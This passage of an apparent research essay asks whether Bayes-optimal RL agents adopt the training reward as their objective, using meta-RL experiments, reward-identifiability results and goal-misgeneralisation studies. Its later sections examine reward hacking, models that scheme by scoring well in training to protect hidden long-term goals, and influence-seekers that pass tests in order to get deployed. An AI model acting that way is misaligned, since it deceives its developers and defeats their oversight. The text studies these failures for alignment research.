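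If another policy earns more than a model on the same tasks, the model's Bayes gap is at least the difference, even when the optimum is unknown. In the first 50 pulls, the larger Qwen model trained on payouts earned 0.81 per pull, and its supervised version earned 0.92. Both versions use the same network, so the network can represent a policy at least as good as the supervised one. The difference adds up to about 5.5 points of reward over the length of a training game, though its exact size is uncertain because there were only 64 test games. Discounting is unlikely to explain the difference, because most of it arises early in the game, when discounted rewards count most.

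The simple greedy rule earned 0.91, also more than this model. Judging by its record, the rule tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the best average. Excessive greed was therefore probably not the model's main problem in games of the length used in training.

RL on payouts raised the smaller model's average reward over the first 50 pulls only from 0.39 to 0.41, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.92. The network could therefore represent a much better policy than the one RL found, even though RL training used fresh tasks, a full summary of the history and no KL penalty. Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many earlier choices led to a reward.

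Schmied and colleagues added a reward of 1 each time the model tried a new button, and the share of buttons tried rose from 50% to 70%. Although this bonus changed the training objective, the resulting policy achieved lower regret on the original objective than ordinary RL did.

### Learning from one attempt to the next

Jiang and colleagues developed LaMer, a method that trains a model over three attempts at the same task. They compared it with several ordinary RL methods, using the small Qwen3-4B model and giving each method the same number of attempts per update. Training lasted 300 epochs on Minesweeper and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and 150 epochs on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table compares LaMer with the strongest of the ordinary methods.

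| Task | Training | Solved within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary RL | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary RL | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | Ordinary RL | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

By the third attempt, LaMer led by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on Minesweeper and 14 on WebShop. After failing a Minesweeper board once, the LaMer model solved it on the second attempt 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the model trained with ordinary RL. LaMer did worse on first attempts at Minesweeper and WebShop, which is expected if it uses those attempts partly to gather information.

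The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model with ordinary RL couldn't see its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues let it see them, LaMer's lead shrank to 8 points on Sokoban and 14 on Minesweeper, but grew to 15 on WebShop. A model can also succeed within three attempts by trying something different each time, without learning from its failures. LaMer's attempts were more varied than the other model's, so part of its gain may come from that variety.

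LaMer's advantage over ordinary RL carried over to new kinds of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. After training on four other kinds of chores, LaMer succeeded in 81% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58% for ordinary RL. On tasks that involved moving two objects, LaMer succeeded in 50% and ordinary RL in 36%.

A side experiment with LaMer suggests that it still has a Bayes gap. A version that could see only its written reflections on earlier attempts solved 80.5% of Minesweeper boards within three attempts. The standard version could also see the full record of those attempts, but solved 74.4%. More information can't hurt a Bayes-optimal agent, which could always ignore it, so the standard version was probably at least six percentage points below its optimum. This estimate is rough because results vary between training runs and the training objective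 gave later successes less weight.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested whether a habit of learning from earlier attempts carries over to different games. They used their method, ORBIT, to train Qwen3 models on five games, including Wordle and blackjack, with three attempts per game. Training lasted only 100 steps, without a KL penalty. They then tested the models on maze navigation and the code-breaking game Mastermind, which were not used in this training.

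On the third attempt, the 8-billion-parameter ORBIT model solved 55% of the mazes and 59% of the Mastermind codes. A model trained on the same games with single-attempt rewards solved 45% and 21%. Without RL, the model had solved about 22% and 27%, so single-attempt training improved its maze results but made its Mastermind results slightly worse. Averaged across the two games, the 14-billion-parameter ORBIT model matched GPT-5.2, a much larger OpenAI model from late 2025.

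Lin and colleagues also compared their models with algorithms that plan ahead. For Mastermind, they found an exactly optimal player by checking every possible guess and response. There are 120 possible codes, and an optimal player who fails twice starts the third attempt with feedback from six guesses, which should almost always be enough to find the code. A 59% success rate is well below that, but the models had never trained on Mastermind, so the shortfall is not a Bayes gap for the training distribution.

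Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, wanted the model to use early attempts mainly for learning. They rewarded each attempt for its improvement on the one before. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards for three attempts, the total is

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃.

In principle, MAGE rewards only the last attempt, so early failures aren't penalized. In practice, Yang and colleagues also discounted later attempts, so earlier ones still counted somewhat. They trained Qwen3-4B for 150 epochs on most tasks and 300 on Sokoban. By the final attempt on WebShop, MAGE reached 100%, ordinary RL 80% and LaMer 70%. On Sokoban, MAGE reached 77%, ordinary RL 72% and LaMer 69%. On a version of WebShop outside the training distribution, MAGE reached 96% and ordinary RL 69%.

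In tests by Yang and colleagues, LaMer did worse than ordinary RL on two tasks where Jiang and colleagues had found it did much better. Both teams used the same base model, but only Yang and colleagues let it reason at length before acting. The benefit of training over several attempts therefore seems to depend heavily on the setup.

In a simple form of poker, MAGE also scored 65.6%, which its developers call the theoretical upper bound. But ordinary RL reached the same score, and the model scored 64.8% with prompting alone. Since the model was already within a point of the limit without training, the result shows very little about how well training taught it to adapt.

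These studies show that ordinary RL doesn't reliably teach a model to learn from its failed attempts, but they don't show that the resulting policy is far from optimal for its own training objective. If training rewards each attempt separately and the model never sees the earlier ones, preparing for a second attempt brings no extra reward. A policy could then repeat the same mistake every time and still be Bayes-optimal for its training. Whether a model learns to adapt between attempts therefore depends partly on whether the developer treats those attempts as one task or as separate tasks.

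### Rewarding useful questions

Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *ECHO*, give a clearer example of ordinary RL falling short of its own optimum. In their main game, the model asks questions to find a secret number, which lies between 1 and 100 in training. Most of the reward for each question comes from the share of remaining candidates that the answer rules out:

(candidates before − candidates after) / candidates before.

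This term is 0.5 for a question that halves the number of candidates, whether 50 or 5 remain, and zero for a question whose answer the model could already have worked out.

Nath and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to find a number by asking questions, once with ordinary RL and once with ECHO, using the same environment and reward function. Ordinary RL added up the rewards for a whole game and gave every question in it the same credit. ECHO compared each question's reward with the rewards for questions at the same turn in parallel games. The model found the number in 8% of games before training, 15% after ordinary RL and 45% after ECHO. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far larger Anthropic model without special training for the game, found it in 43%. After ordinary RL, 39% of the Qwen model's questions ruled out no candidates, compared with 19% after ECHO.

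ECHO's policy very probably also earned more total reward, since the reward depends mainly on ruling out candidates and finding the number. If so, ordinary RL ended well below what the same network could achieve on the same objective, because its training signal didn't show which questions had helped.

ECHO's policy need not be optimal either, because ECHO gives a question no credit for making later questions more useful. A Bayes-optimal player would count that benefit. Nath and colleagues also report an 86% success rate for a reference player, but that player knows the secret number when it chooses its questions, so its score doesn't show how well the best possible player without that knowledge would do.

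## Whether Bayes-optimal behaviour reveals an objective

The fifth premise is that an agent that is Bayes-optimal for a reward has that reward as its objective. To examine it separately from the other premises, suppose that training worked perfectly and the agent reached the global optimum for its training tasks. "Has that reward as its objective" could still mean three different things:

- On the training tasks, the agent acts as if it were maximising the training reward.
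- In new situations, it would also act as if it were maximising that reward.
- It represents reward, or some other goal, and plans its actions to achieve it.

Only the claim about training tasks follows from the theorem, and that claim is true almost by definition. The argument's conclusion also needs at least the claim about new situations, because an implicit objective has to predict what the agent does in them. Ortega and colleagues word their result cautiously, writing that trained agents behave "as if they had a probabilistic model".

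### One policy, many rewards

The same policy can be optimal for many different rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that developers add to guide an agent during training. They wanted to know which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their answer, potential-based shaping, gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero once the task has ended. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives

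new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a whole task, the potential of each state along the way is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. Only the potential of the starting state remains. It changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other kind of change is safe without further assumptions about the environment.

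In the two-pull game, the state is the history and γ is 1. Suppose the history "the unknown arm failed" has a potential of 2 and every other history has a potential of 0. A failure on the first pull now pays 2, while a success pays only 1. After a failure, the second pull pays 2 less than before, so the safe arm pays −1.45 and the unknown arm pays −1.67 on average. The best plan is still to start with the unknown arm and stay with it only after a success. It still earns

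0.5 × (1 + 2/3) + 0.5 × (2 − 1.45) = 1.108.

Someone who looked only at the rewards for the first pull would conclude that this player wants the arm to fail.

This ambiguity is mostly harmless. The potentials cancel however likely the arm is to pay, so the original and shaped rewards also have the same optimal policy in new versions of the game. The problem for premise 5 comes from rewards that agree only in training. For example, a reward of 1 for every pull that follows the Bayes-optimal rule, and 0 for any other pull, has the same optimal policy in the two-pull game. Chen and colleagues trained a model on a similar reward for matching the choices of the UCB algorithm. Suppose the player reads a notice that unknown arms will pay only a third of the time from now on. A player who wants payouts would switch to the safe arm, while a player who wants to follow the original rule would continue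 as before. If no such notice appeared in training, the training record does not distinguish these two players.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much optimal behaviour reveals about a reward in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). In a known environment, one can construct a reward compatible with the behaviour by choosing any value for each state, then setting the rewards so that optimal actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short by any amount. If an observer sees only what the agent does, the reward in states the agent never visits can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make those states attractive enough to draw the agent away from its usual path.

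Skalse and colleagues also show that a small change in the environment can give compatible reward functions different optimal policies. Suppose an agent can either take a guaranteed reward of 0.4 or toss a fair coin. One reward function gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and another gives 0 for heads and 1 for tails. Tossing has an expected reward of 0.5 under both, so it is optimal under both. If the agent is then given a coin that it knows lands heads 90% of the time, the expected reward of tossing is 0.9 under the first function and 0.1 under the second, so tossing is optimal only under the first. The general theorem relies on rewards that depend on the outcome of an action, as these do.

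Their work is about inferring an unknown reward from data, whereas a developer knows which reward was used in training. But knowing the reward isn't enough to predict what the agent will do outside training. The reward function explains why training selected the policy, but the policy may still generalise in a way that is optimal under a different compatible reward.

### Beliefs can stand in for values

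A similar ambiguity exists between what an agent believes and what it values. Average reward over tasks weights each task's reward by the task's probability, so halving a task's probability and doubling its rewards leaves its contribution to the average unchanged.

Suppose one player believes an unknown arm is equally likely to be good or bad, and values every reward equally. Another believes a good arm is a third as likely as a bad one, but cares three times as much about rewards in games with a good arm. The two players rank all plans in the same order. New evidence multiplies the odds of a good arm by the same factor for both, so they also make the same choices after every history. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive a single set of beliefs and values from an agent's choices, but only by assuming, among other things, that an outcome is worth the same whatever the true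 state of the world.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on some RL algorithms as changing their initial estimates of each action's value. Someone observing the learning process may therefore be unable to tell whether the agent received extra rewards or started with different estimates.

The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, implies that we learn little from knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal for some prior. A plan is admissible if no other plan, including a random mixture of plans, does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. When there are finitely many tasks and plans, every admissible plan is Bayes-optimal for some prior. With infinitely many tasks or plans, the result requires technical conditions, and some admissible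 plans may be only limits of Bayes-optimal ones.

The table shows this for a version of the two-pull game in which the unknown arm is either good, paying 80% of the time, or bad, paying 20% of the time.

| Plan | Average total with a good arm | Average total with a bad arm | Best if the chance of a good arm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arm twice | 1.10 | 1.10 | below 48% |
| Unknown arm, then stay only after a success | 1.55 | 0.68 | 48–85% |
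| Unknown arm twice | 1.60 | 0.40 | above 85% |
| One pull of each arm, regardless of results | 1.35 | 0.75 | never |
| Unknown arm, then stay only after a failure | 1.40 | 0.47 | never |

One can plot each plan as a point, with its two totals as coordinates. Random mixtures of plans fill the space between the points, and the admissible plans lie along the upper right edge. At any place on that edge, a straight line can touch the filled region without cutting through it, and the line's slope corresponds to a prior.

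A cautious player, an adaptive one and a reckless one are therefore all Bayes-optimal for some prior. This description excludes only wasteful plans, and it excludes no plans at all if the reward can vary as well as the prior. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts completely at random.

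A defender of premise 5 can fairly reply that the premise concerns a particular reward and a particular task distribution, both of which the developer knows. This makes the premise informative about training tasks, but not about situations that the training distribution leaves out.

### Histories that training rarely or never reaches

Bayes' rule calculates a posterior by dividing by the overall probability of the history. If a history is impossible in every training task, this gives zero divided by zero, so the training distribution doesn't determine what a Bayes-optimal agent should believe or do after it. Ortega and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that acts best after every possible past, but the agent trains only on pasts that occur. Its response to any others depends on how the network generalises.

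An agent at the exact optimum acts optimally after every history it sometimes reaches, but an agent very close to the optimum may act suboptimally after rare ones. Suppose the total reward for an episode is between 0 and 1, and a policy differs from the optimal one only after certain histories, which together occur in 0.0001 of episodes. If both policies face the same tasks and the same random events, they earn the same total reward except in those episodes, where the loss is at most 1. The policy's Bayes gap is therefore at most 0.0001.

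A test of 10,000 episodes would not detect this. Its average score can have a standard error of up to 0.005, which is 50 times the largest possible loss of 0.0001. If scores are that noisy, a developer would need about 100 million episodes for a loss of that size to equal two standard errors. There is also a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 episodes would reach the rare histories. If such histories made up a tenth of cases after deployment, the same policy could lose up to 0.1 per episode on average.

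Training may involve far more episodes than testing. In a run of 5.7 million responses, about 570 would reach a history of this kind, so RL would have some chance to correct the behaviour. Whether it does depends on how much reward the mistake loses and whether the model ever produces a better alternative.

### When a trained agent pursues something else

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their best-known example, they trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles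 but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

More training on the same levels would not necessarily have prevented this. When the coin is always at the end, running to the end earns as much as looking for the coin, so both policies can be optimal. This matters for premise 5 because the failure doesn't depend on training having stopped early.

Langosco and colleagues found other versions of the problem:

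- An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent that earned rewards for opening chests had trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it still tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

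Their definition of goal misgeneralisation resembles the idea of an implicit objective. They compare whether the agent's behaviour in the new environment is better explained by its pursuing some reward or by its following a fixed rule. If the reward explanation fits better, but the agent scores poorly on the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralised. By this standard, the training reward was not the CoinRun agent's implicit objective, even though the agent did very well in training.

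These networks had no memory, so they were not meta-trained in the usual sense. But adding memory would not by itself resolve the ambiguity, because every training history is compatible with both goals.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what determines an agent's preferences when the reward doesn't. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. Each test maze contained two objects, often in combinations the agent had never seen, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. The training reward did not determine most of these choices, so the agents could have chosen erratically.

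The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, fitted to some of the agent's choices. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found with the line and the gem. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and reversing the order could change the final preferences considerably.

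Coherent behaviour in new situations is therefore not evidence that an agent is pursuing its training reward, because the agent can have stable preferences that come from its architecture or earlier training. The agents here were small networks in simple mazes, but a language model also starts RL after a long period of other training.

A similar failure occurs in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models with GRPO. In one version of the training set, option A was always correct. The reward never marked a wrong answer as correct, but a model could maximise it either by solving the problems or by always choosing A.

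They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about chance. The same model got 67% right when trained with shuffled answers. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. Some larger Qwen models remained accurate, so the same ambiguous reward produced different policies across models. The first stage of training asked for only a letter, with no reasoning, which may have made the shortcut easier to learn.

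The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. In a small test on topics such as biology and logic, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training with shuffled answers. In another test, using a single prompt, the model chose between a harmful option and an honest one. It picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Though limited to one prompt, this suggests that the model was choosing by position and had not acquired a preference for harm.

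### What a broad task distribution rules out

The best argument for premise 5 is that modern training is much less ambiguous than these experiments. If an agent is exactly optimal on a wide range of tasks, we can rule out any rival goal that would earn less reward on at least one of them. A model trained on thousands of environments can't succeed in all of them by running to the right or choosing option A.

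The CoinRun experiments support this argument. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, and the agent became much more likely to pursue the coin in new levels. Ignoring the coin would have lost the agent at most 2% of the available reward, yet this was enough to influence a goal that most of the training had left ambiguous. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 paper that repeated the experiment, similarly reports that when coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find them anywhere in the level.

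Developers can also seek out informative tasks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that choosing training levels by the agent's regret helps to prevent goal misgeneralization. Levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy may be rare, but an agent that follows the proxy has high regret on them, so choosing by regret can give them much more weight than they have in the original distribution. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest that data from several environments could reduce ambiguity about a reward.

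The number of environments matters less than whether they distinguish between the possible goals. If a rival goal had a 99.9% chance of agreeing with the reward in any one environment, and the environments were independent, it would have only a 0.005% chance of agreeing in all 10,000. But environments built by the same developer, with similar instructions and similar automatic checks, are not independent. The goal "make the automatic check pass" may agree with the reward in all of them, and so may "do what the instructions ask", as long as the checks are accurate. Adding more environments of the same kind won't distinguish between these goals. The CoinRun levels already varied widely in layout, but this did not help until the coin's position varied too.

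Optimal behaviour across a broad distribution of environments also doesn't rule out separate goals for different kinds of environment. Separate goals are more complex than one general goal, so they may be harder to learn. But that depends on which policies networks tend to learn, and doesn't follow from the learned policy being optimal.

### From general competence to a world model

It is more plausible that an agent represents a goal and plans towards it if the agent can predict the consequences of its actions. Richens and colleagues prove that sufficiently general agents have a "world model", which comes close to this ability. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another.

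Their proof extracts these probabilities by giving the agent a choice. Suppose a button opens a door with an unknown probability *P*. The agent's goal is either to start by moving left and then have the door open at most 30 times in 100 presses, or to start by moving right and then have it open more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the option more likely to succeed, so its first move reveals whether *P* is above or below about 0.3. Repeating the choice with other thresholds narrows *P* down further.

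If the agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when *n* is 101 and 0.0075 when *n* is 10,001. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

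The theorem assumes a deterministic agent in a finite environment with fixed rules, where the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act randomly, and requires competence on fewer goals. For agents that act randomly, δ must be below one half. The goals must include some with several steps, since an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about these probabilities, as Richens and colleagues prove.

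A language model that follows varied instructions over long tasks resembles the agents in these theorems, so they give some reason to expect it to contain predictive knowledge of its environments. They give much less support to premise 5. In the theorems, the agent receives its goal as an input, and the researcher has to know the goal to interpret the agent's choice. Performing well for whatever goal it receives doesn't show that an agent has a goal of its own. Richens and colleagues also state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An accurate world model can be used to plan for any well-defined objective, so having one isn't evidence that an agent's objective is the training reward rather than something else.

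### Learning within a task and having a goal

Another argument for a represented goal is that RL can produce a learning algorithm inside the network, and this algorithm then carries out the inner loop of meta-training. Researchers call this learned optimisation.

One conjecture about how this might happen is that, if some observations correlate with reward, the agent tends to learn to recognise when it is getting closer to valuable states. If it can also observe the effects of its actions, it can learn which of them helped. Because the task determines which states are valuable, the agent has to represent the features that distinguish one task from another. It can use its memory to refine this representation as it gains experience.

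This account fits the experiments on small networks well. Extending it from learning to planning is more speculative. Conjecture suggests that an agent could sample a few likely versions of its task, predict what each action would lead to in them, and choose the action that works best overall. It also acknowledges that a network might instead learn shortcuts that produce similar choices.

The formula behind this step is also not quite right, because it describes Thompson sampling, whereas a reward-maximising agent has to satisfy the Bellman equation. That equation looks even more like planning, so the correction arguably strengthens Conjecture's suggestion. But the equation specifies which choices are best, and a network can make those choices without using it to calculate them. For example, the simple rule that is optimal for the two-pull game involves no planning.

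Even if a network tracks a posterior, this doesn't give it a goal. Mikulik and colleagues found near-optimal Bayesian updating in networks that only predicted coin tosses and dice rolls, and never received a reward. The same posterior can serve opposite goals. Suppose one player of the original two-pull game wants the highest total and another wants the lowest. Both should start with the unknown arm, because the low scorer also benefits from finding out how often it succeeds. Both then have the same beliefs about the arm after either result, but the high scorer stays after a success and switches after a failure, while the low scorer does the reverse.

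An inner learning algorithm needs some signal of success, which could in principle be the training reward. In a programming task, the signal might instead be a passing test or an error message that disappears. If these signals always accompany reward in training, the agent's adaptation doesn't show whether it responds to them or to the reward. In single-answer tasks, the model never sees its reward, so the inner algorithm can't respond to it.

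A model can also represent the right answer without acting on it. After the training in which option A was always correct, some of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested worked out the correct number in their written reasoning and then chose A. This happened on 66% of the test questions for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, according to another language model that judged the reasoning, and on 19% according to a stricter check that looked only at the last number in the reasoning. Both rates are well above the 6% and zero found for the same model trained with shuffled answers.

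Evidence that an agent represents a goal would therefore have to connect the representation to the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues describe how interpretability researchers do this for features of the world. They change a network's internal representation of a feature and check whether the network acts as if the world had changed. The corresponding test for a goal would be to change the representation of the goal and see whether the agent starts planning towards the new goal.

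## What can be said about objectives when training stops early

Real training runs stop before the global optimum, while the model's starting habits still affect its behavior. Predicting its objectives therefore requires considering both which motives the reward strengthens and which motives the model already had or was likely to come across by chance.

### Selection and priors

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 post by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, treats a model's behaviour as the result of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that influence its actions. RL strengthens a pattern when the actions it causes earn reward. Some patterns are narrow, such as one that closes a bracket after the model opens one. A pattern counts as a motivation if it favours actions that the model believes will lead to a certain result, such as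 a passed test or many paperclips in the distant future.

A motivation is "fit" if acting on it gives it more influence over the deployed model. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a network that judges responses. An agent that cares only about passing correct tests earns a high reward, but one that also satisfies faulty tests and tailors its responses to what the reward model scores highly earns more. So when the reward is flawed, the developers' intended goal is usually not the fittest one.

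Several very different motivations can earn equal reward, so influences other than reward must determine which one the model learns. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences "implicit priors". Pretraining favours behaviour that resembles human text. Simplicity may favour one general goal over hundreds of separate habits, because it takes fewer of the network's weights to represent. Speed may favour the habits, because they need less reasoning before each action.

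Priors can also preserve motivations that are not the fittest. The post describes AI systems as "unlikely to be trained to optimal behavior". Many current models probably finish RL without learning some forms of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the outcome of training to a sample from a Bayesian posterior, in which a strong prior can outweigh a moderate amount of evidence.

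Suppose the automatic check is faulty in 1% of environments, where cheating earns 1 and honest work earns 0. Averaged over all environments, a general motive of pursuing reward earns 0.01 more than one of working honestly. With β = 0.05, the odds of the reward-pursuing motive at the KL-penalised optimum are e^0.2, or about 1.22, times what they were at the start. If the honest motive was 1,000 times as likely at the start, it is still about 820 times as likely at the optimum.

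A narrow habit of cheating in the faulty environments is much more likely to develop. Its advantage there is the full 1, which multiplies its odds by about 485 million. The penalty therefore favours small changes to existing behaviour over a new general motive, provided that the model can recognise the faulty environments and change its behaviour only there.

Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their approach predicts little if motives depend heavily on the order of events in training. For instance, a model that loses reward for a crude hack early on may never try a subtle version that would have worked. In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen added that their approach leaves out reflection, in which an AI system reasons about its own goals and revises them. Mallen thinks reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations.

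### A race between two ways of earning reward

*Physics of RL* (March 2026) describes part of this selection process mathematically. It divides a model's responses into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that don't. In a given environment, let *p* be the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, *a* the expected reward with it and *b* the expected reward without it. The model's average reward is then

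p a + (1 − p) b.

The post calls *a* the reward-seeking skill and *b* the local skill, because *b* depends on habits suited to that environment. The skill gap is a − b. Training changes all three quantities. If we write each as a sigmoid, as in the earlier growth equations, gradient ascent on the average reward gives

d logit(p)/dt = k_p p(1 − p)(a − b)

d logit(a)/dt = k_a p a(1 − a)

d logit(b)/dt = k_b (1 − p) b(1 − b).

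Logit means log-odds, and the constants k_p, k_a and k_b are learning speeds. Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more than the alternative. Each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it, so a rare kind of reasoning improves slowly. With several environments, progress in one adds to progress in the others by an amount that depends on how similar they are.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win either by starting with an advantage and spreading before the local skill catches up, or by starting level and improving faster. Both skills can eventually earn the full reward, and once they do, nothing pushes *p* in either direction. How often the model reasons about reward therefore depends on which skill was ahead during training and for how long, not on the global optimum.

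The variety of environments matters because reward-seeking reasoning may carry over from one to another when local habits do not. Suppose that reward-seeking reasoning transfers fully, local habits don't transfer at all, and all learning speeds are 1. Suppose also that reward-seeking earns a constant reward of 0.6 in every environment, while local habits start at 0.2 and improve. If the model starts with reward-seeking reasoning in 1% of its responses, it needs just under 60 environments for that share to reach one half before local habits catch up. It needs about 550 if the share starts at 0.1%, and about 5,400 if it starts at 0.01%.

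The main result of *Physics of RL* is that the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training has to be before it dominates. The boundary where this happens is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. The same pattern appeared in simulations where environments differed in starting skill, learning speed and similarity to one another. The numbers depend on invented constants, so we can't compare them with the 10,000 environments of a real run.

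The result requires reward-seeking to have an advantage in skill, and the equations assume this advantage without explaining it. If the grader is accurate and the task is clear, reasoning about the grader may earn no more reward than doing the task well. An advantage is more likely when the grader has flaws or rewards something the instructions leave out.

The post's author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including that responses fall into just two types and that the two skills are independent. In practice, a model that gets better at programming also gets better at satisfying a code grader. The author thinks including this effect would make reward-seeking more likely to win, and proposes training language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure the transfer, then checking whether the equations fit.

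One commenter also pointed out that the equations leave out how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking works only on top of a local skill, a network may do better to improve that skill, but if reward-seeking replaces many local skills, it may be easier to learn than all of them. The commenter added that arithmetic probably transfers widely too, and it isn't reward-seeking. This limits what the main result can show, because diverse training should favour any general and useful pattern, including careful attention to what the user asked for.

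### How much training each prediction needs

The argument from Bayes-optimality that models pursue reward is based on the assumption that training reaches the global optimum. The selection argument can support the same conclusion without this assumption. Its conditions are that the model sometimes reasons about its reward, that doing so is advantageous, and that there is enough transfer between environments. All three can hold midway through training.

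Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues instead that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent. For example, rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the computations that recognise trash, move towards it and put it away. Turner concludes that deep RL agents will not come to value the reward signal intrinsically and above all else. Turner adds that reward is not best understood as a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are, because its effect is to change the network.

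This view doesn't require convergence, since every update affects the model. It is also compatible with convergence, because a large enough collection of habits could get the maximum reward on every training task. The view has difficulty with new tasks. When the model's habits fail in an environment but it can work out what would score well there, RL strengthens that more general reasoning. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, how far this goes depends on how varied the incentives are. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one habit for each could be enough.

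Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming considers models that have goals beyond the training episode and seek reward as a means to them. A model with the goal of gaining long-term power, for example, has a reason to score well so that training leaves its goal intact and developers deploy it. Almost any long-term goal provides the same reason, so there are far more goals of this kind than ways of valuing reward for its own sake. One commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's post objected that counting goals this way proves nothing without an explanation of which goals networks tend to learn.

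Scheming doesn't need a global optimum either, but the model must be capable enough to understand that it is in training and judge correctly when it is safe to act on its real goal. Once it can do this, scoring highly protects whatever goal it has, even one it acquired by accident early on. A much longer run might then undo the scheming. If the model only pursues reward in training, the reasoning that connects reward to its long-term goal may gradually disappear, leaving a model that simply pursues reward.

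In a January 2026 post, Redwood Research places reward-seeking in a wider family of motives it calls fitness-seeking. A model might pursue reward for the whole episode, or care only about the return on its current action, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. If training gives only a single reward at the end, both motives lead to the same behaviour, so more of that training can't distinguish them, but separate feedback on individual actions can.

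The influence-seeker, another member of the family, pursues influence over the deployed model's behaviour even at the cost of reward. Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that could distinguish it from a reward-seeker, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker accepts, but an influence-seeker refuses because accepting would give developers a reason not to deploy it. Developers who keep retraining models until they pass may therefore select for influence-seekers. This selection happens over repeated rounds of training and testing, so it doesn't depend on any single run converging.

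### Early stopping cuts both ways

A short run gives a rare pattern, such as reasoning about the grader, less time to take over, but it also gives unwanted behaviour less time to disappear. If a pattern earns 1 less reward than the alternative, the earlier growth equation runs in reverse, so the pattern takes exactly as long to fall from one half of responses to 1% as a successful pattern takes to rise from 1% to one half. If it earns only 0.01 less, the fall takes 100 times as long, and if it earns the same, the reward never removes it.

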